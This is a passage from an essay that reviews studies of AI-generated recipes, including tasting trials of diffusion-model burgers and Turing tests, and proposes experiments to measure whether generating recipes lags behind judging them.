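Schön's main example is an AI recipe for Germknödel, a kind of yeast dumpling. The ingredients look right, but the dough comes out so runny that she can't shape it. Anyone who has made yeast dough can feel this while kneading, as well as when too much butter is keeping the dough from rising. She concludes that people can only tell whether a recipe works by cooking it, then touching and tasting the result.

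She accepts that reading helps up to a point. Someone who knows spaghetti Bolognese will doubt a version that contains rasam, an Indian spice mix. But reading may not be enough when the dish is unfamiliar or depends on exact proportions. Cookbook readers face the same uncertainty but seldom worry, because they trust that the author cooked the dish first, whereas nobody has cooked a recipe that a model has just written.

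This argument shows a limit on validating recipes, but not on generating them. The dough was too runny whether or not anyone had touched it, and using less milk would have fixed it even if no one had tested the change. Schön herself says that AI recipes may turn out delicious. A model could write valid recipes without being able to confirm them, just as a learner can write valid strings without knowing which language they come from.

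To show a limit on generating recipes, Schön would also have to show that a writer can find the right proportions only by handling dough, but her example suggests otherwise. Suppose successful dumpling recipes use about half as much milk as flour by weight. A model can learn that ratio from the numbers in the recipes, and a reader who knows it can reject a recipe with equal weights of both without making the dough. The ratio won't cover every case, since some flours absorb more liquid than others, but human authors have the same problem. Schön says that no written recipe, whatever its source, can convey how a tomato should feel in the hand.

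She also argues that the success or failure of an AI recipe reflects the cook's skill and not the machine's. She is right that a good cook can rescue a poor recipe, so a good meal is weak evidence that the recipe was good. But the recipe matters too. When researchers had one group of chefs cook five burgers from AI-generated recipes, tasters liked some much more than others, which we wouldn't expect if only the cooks' skill mattered.

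### How AI recipes read

*Can a machine think like a Chef?* (Bagler and Goel, 2024) describes what the researchers call a Turing test for chefs. They built a collection of more than 118,000 traditional recipes from 74 countries and a program, Ratatouille, that writes new ones. Final-year hospitality students in New Delhi read both traditional and generated recipes and rated each from 0 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). The researchers screened the students for their ability to tell real recipes from fake ones and turned the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts. The result was an F1 score of 69.88%, which they describe as barely passing.

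Very different results could produce that score. Suppose half the recipes were real, and the score measures how well the students picked out the real ones. Students would score 70% if they classified 70% of each kind correctly, but also if they accepted every real recipe and 86% of the fakes. Someone who called every recipe real without reading it would score 67%. The F1 score alone is therefore poor evidence that the recipes can pass for real ones. The test also involved no cooking, though Bagler and Goel say they are now running studies in which expert tasters assess the dishes.

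Researchers at Utah State University compared recipe blogs by students in a food literacy course with blogs that an AI wrote in the students' style. Gilbert reports in *Stirring Up Trouble* that readers gave the two similar ratings for how easy the recipes seemed, how common the ingredients were and how long the dishes would take, but rated the AI's recipes as slightly less affordable. These ratings reflect readers' expectations, and a recipe can look quick to someone who has never made it. The students' blogs are also a modest standard of comparison.

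About 43% of the readers said that knowing an AI had written a recipe wouldn't affect their willingness to try it. Among the rest, the most common worry was that an AI can't taste a dish or improve it. Others expected a bland average of existing recipes. *Would you trust an AI chef?* found that people trusted AI recipes as much as traditional ones for standard dishes, but less for innovative ones. That caution makes sense if a model relies mainly on a record of what other people have cooked, because the record is less useful for a dish that nobody has made.

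How plausible a recipe seems also depends on who reads it. Stacy Bevan, who teaches dietetics at Utah State, told Gilbert that AI has suggested unsuitable foods for people with diabetes or kidney disease, and that such advice can look good to inexperienced people. She expects experienced cooks to notice and correct errors in a recipe. She said she and many other people rely on reviews from those who have tried a recipe. A new AI recipe has no reviews, so an inexperienced cook can judge it by little except how well it reads.

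### Do the recipes work?

The best-known failures date from 2023, when the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave ran a chatbot that suggested meals. Schön, drawing on a report in The Guardian, lists a vegetable stir-fry with Oreo biscuits, a "rice surprise" containing bleach, and a dangerous "aromatic water mix". The Guardian reported in its headline that one recipe would create chlorine gas. The supermarket added a notice that no human had reviewed the recipes.

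These failures are weak evidence that a recipe writer needs a sense of taste, because people learn that bleach is poisonous from labels and warnings, and a model can learn it from text too. Schön believes that nobody was harmed because users could see the danger by reading. We also can't tell from these examples how often the bot failed, since newspapers report the worst recipes and ignore the ordinary ones. Schön cites a test from the same year in which Değerli and Tatlisu found that ChatGPT gave useful recipes for classics such as osso buco and adapted recipes satisfactorily for gluten-free and vegetarian diets. The quality depended heavily on how they worded the request.

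Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) examined the contents of a model's recipes more systematically in *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*. They had the open model Mixtral write five recipes for each of 20 dishes, including paella, gyoza and coleslaw, and kept the best one for each dish. Seven people then spent 148 hours comparing the ingredients and steps with those in 18 web recipes for each dish.

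The annotators found exact matches for all but 8 of the 247 ingredients. The exceptions included black beans in chilli con carne and mustard in coleslaw, and further searches found recipes containing each of the eight. Kvapil and Fajčík infer that Mixtral uses only ingredients that appeared in its training data. But a cook who invented her own chilli would probably get the same result, because almost any sensible ingredient is already in some chilli recipe online. If a dish has 20 optional ingredients, each with a precedent somewhere, there are about a million ways to combine them, and this method would count every combination as memorised.

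Precedents for a recipe's ingredients are mild evidence that the recipe is valid, since they make a bizarre addition less likely. But Kvapil and Fajčík didn't compare quantities, so Schön's runny dough, which has the right ingredients in the wrong amounts, would easily pass their test.

The steps were less familiar, and the annotators found no exact match for 29 of them, about 8%. Twelve of those came from one recipe, a fettuccine Alfredo in which Mixtral made the pasta from scratch while all 18 web recipes used ready-made pasta. Kvapil and Fajčík haven't yet checked whether a wider search would find the missing steps too.

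They also give examples of nonsense from Mixtral's output, and these have different causes:

- For svíčková, a Czech beef dish, the model told the cook to cut the meat into cubes. Cooks should leave it whole and slice it before serving. Kvapil and Fajčík suspect that the model simply didn't know the dish, so more text about Czech food might prevent the mistake.
- One recipe for tzatziki got stuck in a loop, adding half a cup each of chopped avocado, beets, asparagus, broccoli and other vegetables until the model reached its output limit. Any reader would notice this fault, and it has nothing to do with taste.
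- Their example of a faulty instruction is to use a paper towel to draw the moisture out of grated cucumber. The towel would fall apart. Few people would think to write that down, so this is the kind of error that the bodily view predicts.

We can't tell from this study how often Mixtral writes a valid recipe. Kvapil and Fajčík discarded four of every five recipes before the comparison, partly because of obvious faults, and they leave measuring nonsense to future work. They also judged the recipes by reading them, so they could have missed faults that only show up when someone cooks the dish.

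### Burgers that people tasted

Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) went further in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* and served the results to people. Their model had even less information about taste than a language model does. It learned from 2,216 burger recipes on Food.com, which the researchers reduced to lists of ingredients and their weights. The model received no cooking instructions, reviews or descriptions of flavour.

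It is a diffusion model. During training, a program scrambles a real recipe over 1,000 small steps, and a neural network learns to reverse the damage. To write a new recipe, the model starts from a fully scrambled one and repairs it step by step. One network decides which of 146 ingredients to include, and a second then sets the weight of each chosen ingredient. In the first network's training, each ingredient had a small chance at every step of switching between present and absent.

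The model's recipes closely matched the human ones in how often each ingredient appeared, which ingredients occurred together and how many ingredients a burger contained. It predicted the quantities in recipes it hadn't seen poorly, with an average error of 101.9 grams. But that error measures prediction, so the quantities in the model's own recipes may still work.

To choose burgers without tasting them, Tac and colleagues used popularity as a substitute for taste. They drew a million samples, discarded those too close to existing recipes, and kept the recipe that came up most often. Two recipes counted as the same if they had the same ingredients and no quantity differed by a factor of two or more. Like the sharpening method described earlier, this selects outputs using the model's own probabilities. They chose two "delicious" burgers this way, the second further from any recipe in the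 training data. For a "nutritious" burger, they took the most frequent recipe among the top 5% on a healthy eating index. They chose two "sustainable" burgers in a similar way, using a score for environmental impact.

They then served the five burgers and a Big Mac to 101 volunteers at a restaurant in San Francisco, without revealing which was which. Everyone rated all six from 1 (dislike very much) to 7 (like very much). The table gives the average ratings that Tac and colleagues report in their text. A dash means they found no statistically significant difference from the Big Mac.

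| Burger | Main ingredient | Overall liking | Flavour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | Beef | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Delicious 1 | Beef | – | 5.8 | – |
| Delicious 2 | Beef | 5.7 | 5.8 | – |
| Sustainable 1 | Mushroom | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Sustainable 2 | Beef and mushroom | – | – | – |
| Nutritious | Beans | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Delicious Burger 2 was the only burger that people liked more overall than the Big Mac, but the evidence for this is weak. If people really liked the two equally, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, based on the published averages and spreads. But the researchers made 15 such comparisons without correcting for the number. If the comparisons were independent and no burger really differed from the Big Mac, the chance of at least one apparent difference would still be over 50%. Their test also treated the ratings of two burgers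 as coming from separate groups of people. Comparing each person's own two ratings would probably have given a clearer answer. The study is better evidence that Delicious Burger 2 was at least about as good as a Big Mac.

The comparison may also have favoured the AI burgers. The researchers bought the Big Mac, while chefs cooked the others for the tasting. A freshly cooked burger might beat a fast-food one whatever recipe the chefs used.

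The chefs supplied much of what a recipe normally contains. An executive chef decided how to shape, season, cook and assemble each burger, and added salt to taste. For Delicious Burger 2, the model listed the cheese and sauce only as "other cheese" and "other sauce". The chef chose Gruyère and rémoulade, and cooked the patty with sliced onions pressed against the pan. For Delicious Burger 1, the model specified 151 grams of beef and a 30-gram bun. The chef had to trim a brioche bun heavily to get it down to 30 grams, less than half the researchers' estimate for a Big Mac bun.

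The chefs' skill can't explain everything, though, because they also cooked the Nutritious Burger, which scored below the midpoint of the scale. About half the tasters called it dry, compared with 18% for the Big Mac. Its ingredient list had no sauce, tomato or cheese, and the chefs weren't allowed to add any. An experienced cook might have predicted the dryness from the list, but the method for choosing the burger couldn't detect it. All 101 tasters ate meat at least occasionally, so the low score may also reflect their preference for beef.

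The ingredient list therefore made a difference, but the experiment didn't show whether the model's lists were better or worse than human ones, because the chefs didn't cook any of the human recipes under the same rules. It also didn't show how good the model's burgers usually are, because the tasters tried only five, all selected from huge numbers of samples.

The model could also reproduce the Big Mac, which wasn't in its training data. McDonald's keeps the recipe secret, so Tac and colleagues averaged four copycat recipes from the web and generated burgers until one matched. This took 7.3 million samples on average, so each sample had about a 1 in 7.3 million chance of matching. A program that picked seven of the 146 ingredients at random would need about 242 billion tries just to get the ingredients right. But random picking is a weak baseline, since beef, buns and onions each appear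 in more than half of the human recipes.

The 7.3 million tries cast doubt on using a recipe's frequency among the samples to measure taste. At that rate, a million samples would contain a Big Mac only about one time in seven, so a rule that keeps the most frequent recipe in a million would almost certainly miss one of the most popular burgers in the world. The tries don't show that good burgers are rare, because matching one particular burger is a much stricter task than making a good one.

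The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a generator must be able to taste. The model had no information about flavour except which ingredients people combine and in what amounts, and its most frequent combinations made burgers that people enjoyed. It learned from the choices of people who had presumably tasted their own food. But it produced only a good list of ingredients, which a person with a sense of taste turned into a recipe.

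### Good designs and poor forecasts

Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, tested how well models design food and how well they predict its taste, and found much better results for design. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

For the design task, researchers gave the model o1-preview the details of a plant-based product and tasters' comments, and asked it to propose experiments to improve the product. Food scientists did the same task, then rated proposals by the model and by a colleague without knowing which was which. On average, they estimated that working with the model would save 45% of their time, compared with 22% for the colleague. They also rated the model's proposals as more specific and more accurate, though the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance.

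The forecasting task used tasters' ratings of 41 plant-based products, with at least 100 people rating each. The models had to predict from two products' ingredients and nutritional information which one tasters had found saltier, juicier, meatier or more satisfying overall. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, again o1-preview, was right 64% of the time, while a set of simple rules was right 67%. One rule picked the product with more protein as the meatier one, and another picked the product with more fat and salt as the more satisfying.

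The simple rules did worse than o1-preview on meatiness, scoring 48%, slightly below guessing, compared with the model's 66%. But they did better on overall satisfaction, with 73% to the model's 64%. When Thomas and colleagues kept only the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, the scores on overall satisfaction rose to 86% for the rules and 81% for the model.

The two tasks had different standards, so the results don't show that o1-preview generates better than it judges. The food scientists assessed the designs by reading them, and nobody ran the experiments to see whether the products improved. The forecasts had to match what people reported after eating. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second simply because plausible proposals are easier to produce than correct forecasts. The design task also came with tasters' comments, so the model didn't have to work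 out what was wrong with the product, whereas it had no such help in the forecasting task.

We also don't know how well people would do at the same forecasts, because Thomas and colleagues didn't ask any food scientists to compare products from their labels. If experts also scored about 64%, the problem would be that labels reveal too little, even to people who have eaten all their lives.

The models did no better at predicting which of two similar recipes had the higher rating on Food.com. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 64% of the time, and 85% of the time for the quarter of pairs with the largest gap in ratings. The models were least accurate when both recipes were vegetarian, and they tended to favour meat dishes more than the human raters did. Accuracy was similar for recipes that appeared after the models' release, so memory of the ratings can't fully explain the results.

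Forecasts were somewhat better when people chose food by reading about it. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues asked models to redesign a restaurant menu to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 75% without making customers less satisfied. The models removed all the meat, and satisfaction fell. The researchers then had a model write 20 new plant-based dishes and rate them along with the 36 on the original menu, and used an optimisation program to choose the best 36 within limits on emissions and animal welfare. When the model was o1-preview, the emissions from people's choices fell by 79%, with no measurable drop in their satisfaction with the options.

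Participants in that experiment chose from a written menu and didn't eat anything, so a dish only needed to sound appealing. In 73% of comparisons between two dishes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings correctly predicted which one participants chose more often. That is better than any model's overall score at predicting what tasters would report, although the dishes and comparisons were different.

The weak taste forecasts could reflect the model's inability to taste or a lack of data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (Tac and Kuhl, 2026) reports that food data are scattered across research papers, recipe sites and company databases, and that companies often keep flavour data private. A model trained on public text has therefore learned from many examples of what cooks combine, but from far fewer records of how people rated the taste of a particular product,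 such as a plant-based sausage.

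## How should a claim about generating and judging be tested?

The food experiments tested writing and judging on different material and by different standards, so they can't show how much more ability one takes than the other. The claim that generating "requires far more capability" is also too vague to test until we define "far more". We can make it precise by measuring how much larger, more heavily trained or more recent a model must be to generate at a stated human level than to judge at that level.

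### Measuring the lag

To find the lag, researchers would give both tasks to a series of models and to a group of people, such as professional cooks. They would plot the models' scores as two curves against model size and mark where each curve reaches the cooks' score on that task. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two marks. Here is an invented example:

| | Judging score | Generating score |
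|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 55 | 10 |
| Model with 4 billion | 68 | 25 |
| Model with 16 billion | 79 | 45 |
| Model with 64 billion | 86 | 66 |
| Professional cooks | 75 | 60 |

If we interpolate between the rows on a logarithmic scale, models match the cooks' judging at about 9.7 billion parameters and their writing at about 43 billion, or about 4.5 times as many.

Most studies report the vertical gap instead, which is 34 points for the model with 16 billion parameters. That number depends heavily on how researchers score each test. Correcting for guessing, for instance, removed nearly all of GPT 5.4's average gap. The same correction would hardly change the lag, because it also applies to the cooks' scores, so the curve would still meet the human level at about the same model size.

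Size is the best scale when one developer has trained several models in the same way on the same text. Song and colleagues warn against expecting the same trend with training compute in every model family, so each family needs its own estimate. Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their sizes, so those models have to be compared by release date. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses dates to compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each level of accuracy, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. The same method works for counting the months between the first model to reach a level of accuracy at judging and the first to reach it at generating.

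Some lags won't have ended yet. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes looking back from looking forward. Looking back, we take today's best generator and find out when a model first judged at that level, which works only for levels that generators have already reached. If we instead look forward from today's best judge and ask when a model will write at the same human level, nobody can answer yet. If models have judged like professionals for 18 months and none yet writes like one, researchers should report a lag of at least 18 months. The word-listing experiment described earlier ended with a lag of this kind.

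Researchers should also say beforehand what they will count as a large lag. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in general ability similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag between judging and generating would be small, and would suggest that a model that judges well will soon write well. A lag of several years, or of a hundredfold increase in training compute, would support the claim that generating is much harder than judging.

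A large gap in scores can close quickly if models are improving fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that rate, scores on a task that was 30 points behind would make up the difference in about six months.

The lag is negative if models reach the human level at writing before they reach it at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* reported a similar pattern in 2023 and suggested two causes. Training directly rewards a model for reproducing text, but rewards understanding only when it helps the model do that. Developers may also favour generating because people value it more, since they find it harder. If either explanation is right, a negative lag reflects how developers build models and doesn't show that generating takes less ability.

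The lag also depends on which people we compare models with. If we chose diners who have never cooked, a model would soon write recipes as well as they do, and the lag might be negative even if writing good recipes is very hard. Professional cooks are a better standard because they practise both writing and judging recipes. Even then, a lag of zero means only that models reach the professionals' level on both tasks at the same time, not that the tasks are equally hard.

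A lag in one model family also can't establish what generating requires, because the developer could have trained the model extensively on writing recipes and never on checking them. The evidence would be much stronger if the lag appeared in several families, after similar training on both tasks and with the same amount of reasoning allowed on each.

### Giving both tasks the same material

Each model should write an answer to a request and then, in a new session, judge other candidates for the same request. Davidson and colleagues did this with facts. Researchers must score both the answer and the judgments against the same external standard. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes 3,951 tests of whether ten models' evaluations agreed with what they had generated. Agreement is useful to know about, but it doesn't show that the answer or the judgment is correct, because a model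 can write a bad recipe and then approve it.

Rankings of models can't replace the two curves. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) examines whether the models that judge better also generate better. They could, even if every model learned to judge years before it learned to generate. The rankings also don't always match, so we can't measure one skill and assume the other. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), three Claude Opus models were the strongest generators but only middling judges of facts, with scores of 3.5 to 3.7. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 7.78 but was in the middle of the group at generating.

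The wrong candidates, or foils, should range from obvious to subtle. For a bread recipe, one foil could have ten times the right amount of salt, another twice the right amount of water, and a third 15% too much water. Researchers should report the score for each level of difficulty, because an average depends on how many easy foils they included. They should make each foil by changing a copy of a sound recipe, so that a judge can't identify it by its writing style. They also need some recipes with unintentional mistakes, in case planted ones are easier to spot.

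To test generation, researchers should use the first output for every request, count refusals and unusable answers as failures, and report the base rate. They can then separately test how much selection adds. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compares a generator's average sample with the best of N samples, chosen either by a judge or by how severe the model's written criticisms are. For recipes, researchers could cook both the model's first attempt and the one it prefers out of eight. If the preferred recipe is no better, the model can't use whatever judging ability it has.

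The requests also have to be new, or a model could succeed by copying. Each should include a condition that forces changes in the quantities and the method. If the condition only calls for an unusual garnish, the rest of the recipe could still come from the web. Human writers should receive the same requests, because a condition can be so strict that hardly any recipe would satisfy it. Requests for familiar dishes can serve as a comparison. If a model does as well as professionals on those but much worse than they do on the new ones, it probably relies on existing recipes.

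### Separating sensitivity from bias

A judge's accuracy depends both on how well she can tell faulty recipes from sound ones and on how readily she calls a recipe faulty. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies to any area of psychology in which people have to tell two types of stimulus apart.

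If the judge flags a faulty recipe, that is a hit. If she flags a sound one, it is a false alarm. Her sensitivity, called d-prime, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is her hit rate, F is her false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. A judge who flags faulty and sound recipes equally often has a d′ of 0. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, also gives the usual measure of bias:

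c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to flag anything, and a negative c means that she flags recipes readily.

Suppose one cook flags 75% of faulty recipes and 10% of sound ones, the rates in a teaching example from McMaster University. Her d′ is 0.67 − (−1.28) = 1.95. A second cook flags 98% of faulty recipes and 54% of sound ones, so his d′ is also 1.95 (2.05 − 0.10). If half the recipes are faulty, the share of correct verdicts is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula from University of Birmingham notes.

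| | Faulty recipes flagged | Sound recipes flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cook | 75% | 10% | 82.5% | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Second cook | 98% | 54% | 72% | 1.95 | −1.08 |

The first cook has higher accuracy, but the two are equally good at telling the recipes apart. The second is more suspicious, which might be sensible if a bad recipe could make someone ill. Similarly, a model that approves almost everything could have low accuracy but a respectable d′, and changing its instructions might be enough to correct that tendency.

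These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for faulty and sound recipes. They also can't be used if a judge catches every fault, because z is then infinite. The test therefore needs some faults that even professionals miss.

Researchers should also keep the model's sampling settings fixed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, works like a reward that makes people more or less cautious. In 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature shifted the models' bias but also increased their measured sensitivity. Two models could therefore appear to differ in skill only because they were tested at different temperatures.

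### What a Turing test leaves out

Another test of a generator is whether people can tell its output from a person's, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. If they chose the machine half the time, they did no better than guessing.

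When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, with the same persona, was taken for the human 56% of the time. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. The rate for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%. In a later 15-minute version of the test, the rate for GPT-5 with the persona was 59%.

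A machine can pass such a test because it is good or because the judges are poor. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators could often detect a crude machine, but they might still have missed signs that an expert would notice. Results also varied with the judges: without a persona, Llama won 47% of its games against online workers, which wasn't significantly below chance, but only 26% against students. The model's instructions differed slightly between the two groups, and Jones and Bergen also suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge of campus life. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts, paying people for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback.

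A small test is especially easy to pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finnish in which judges gave 36 final verdicts, of which 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The share of right verdicts was about 3 percentage points higher than the share of wrong ones, but with so few verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −30 to +36 points. The judges could have been guessing, or they could have been skilled enough to be right more than twice as often as wrong.

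GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't have this problem, because it is well above chance. But it also means that interrogators could detect a difference between the model and the people, and usually mistook the model for the human. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a participant fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so people had already done some of the judging. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The models seem to have generated well once someone else had worked out what would convince people.

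Even with expert judges, a Turing test would measure only whether an output is plausible. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a model may have to hide what it knows to pass. A recipe that makes runny dough could pass such a test, while an excellent one could fail for being too tidy.

### Testing recipes in the kitchen

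A better test using recipes would begin with about 55 new briefs. One brief might be for a loaf of chickpea flour and pumpkin that slices cleanly and is made without eggs, yeast or an oven. The researchers would search for published recipes that meet each brief, and replace the brief if they found one.

A model would write one recipe per brief. Home cooks and professional cooks would do the same without cooking anything, and another group of professionals would test and revise their recipes first. Comparing the two groups of professionals would show how much a writer gains from tasting the dish itself, rather than relying on a lifetime of tasting food. An editor would put all the recipes into the same layout and units without changing their content.

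Other cooks would then follow the recipes exactly, without knowing who or what wrote them. Tac and colleagues did part of this by having one group of chefs follow instructions that a different chef had written. Here the instructions would come from the writer being tested, and the cooks couldn't correct a dish by, for example, adding salt or thickening a sauce. If a step was unclear, they would apply a rule agreed in advance and record the problem. Two cooks would make each recipe separately, in case one made a mistake. Someone would check every recipe for danger beforehand, and unsafe ones would stay in the results as failures.

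An assessor who didn't know each recipe's source would decide whether the dish met its brief, which would give the share of valid recipes for each group. With 55 briefs, a model that succeeded on 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The test could distinguish that model from a writer who nearly always succeeds, but not from one who succeeds 75% of the time.

Tasters would then compare the model's dish with a professional's dish for the same brief, in random order and without knowing which was which. The same cooks would make both dishes at the same time, unlike in the burger trial. According to *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026), the tasters in that trial also rated how soft, moist and fatty the patties were. Similar ratings would help explain why people disliked a dish.

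Dishes that fail should stay in the comparison. If 60% of the model's recipes work, tasters prefer half of those to the professional's dish, and the professional's recipes always work, the model wins 30% of all comparisons. Counting only the model's successful dishes would raise its win rate to 50%.

The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose tasters really prefer one source 60% of the time, and we want an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no preference. We need

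n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

If 194 people tasted the same two dishes, the result would apply only to those two recipes. To learn about the model's recipes in general, researchers need many briefs. Verdicts on the same pair of dishes also tend to agree, so ten of them carry less information than ten verdicts on different pairs. If m people taste each pair and their verdicts have correlation ρ, the number of comparisons must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten tasters per pair and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so researchers would need about 543 comparisons instead of 194. Fifty-five briefs with ten tasters each would provide 550.

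Showing that two sources are equally good takes more evidence than finding a difference. If the true preference is exactly 50%, we would need about 860 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that it lies between 45% and 55%. A result near 50% from 550 correlated comparisons would therefore not rule out a modest advantage for either source. Tac and colleagues made no power calculation in advance.

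The same model and the same groups of people would also judge recipes for these briefs. Half would be recipes that worked in the kitchen, and half would be copies with planted faults, ranging from easy to hard to spot. The researchers would cook the faulty copies too, because a change that looks serious may not spoil the dish. Judges would see only one version of each recipe, say whether it would work, and name any fault they found. Naming the fault matters because a judge could reject a bad recipe for an unrelated reason, such as rejecting a runny dough because she dislikes pumpkin.

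Asking a judge to spot faults tests whether she recognises a valid recipe. Recipes that didn't meet their briefs would provide further, unplanned faults for her to spot. To test whether she recognises a good recipe, researchers would ask her to predict which of two working dishes tasters had preferred.

Researchers would repeat this with models of several sizes to draw the two curves. With two cooks per recipe, the three human groups would need 330 cooking sessions and each model another 110. Six models would bring the total to 990. At an hour each, that is about 25 weeks of full-time work for one cook, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

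### Finding out whether a body is needed

If a text-only model wrote new recipes as well as professionals, that would show that a recipe writer doesn't need a body. Many current models have also trained on images, so success by one of them would show only that a writer doesn't need to touch or taste food. Failure by one model would show much less, because the model might lack information that cooks could write down.

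To separate these explanations, the researchers would compare briefs that depend on feeling or tasting unfinished food, such as kneaded dough, with tasks that don't but are just as poorly documented, such as fitting six dishes into one oven. If the model does badly only on the first kind, they would give it detailed notes from cooks who had tried its recipes. They would give another copy of the model cameras, chemical sensors and a robot arm, and let it make the same number of attempts itself. If the notes help as much as the equipment, the model needed results from a kitchen but not its own body. If only the equipment helps, that favours the bodily view, at least for models trained in this way.

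| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Models spot faults as well as professionals years, or a hundredfold in training compute, before they write as well | Generating takes far more capability than judging |
| Models reach the professional level on both tasks within a few months | Generating takes little more capability than judging, relative to professionals |
| Models write as well as professionals before they can spot faults as well | Good writing doesn't require professional-level judging |
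| Readers take the recipes for real ones, but many fail in the kitchen | Models have learned to write plausible recipes but not reliably valid ones |
| The recipes work, but tasters clearly prefer the professionals' dishes | Text teaches validity better than quality; the missing ingredient could be taste or data about taste |
| A text-only model matches professionals who can't test their recipes, but professionals who can test do better than both | Feedback on the particular dish matters more than a lifetime of tasting |
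| The model does badly on doughs but catches up after reading cooks' notes | The model lacked information, and a body isn't needed |
| The model does badly on doughs but not on equally poorly documented tasks, notes and further training on text don't help, and its own sensing and cooking do | A body is needed |
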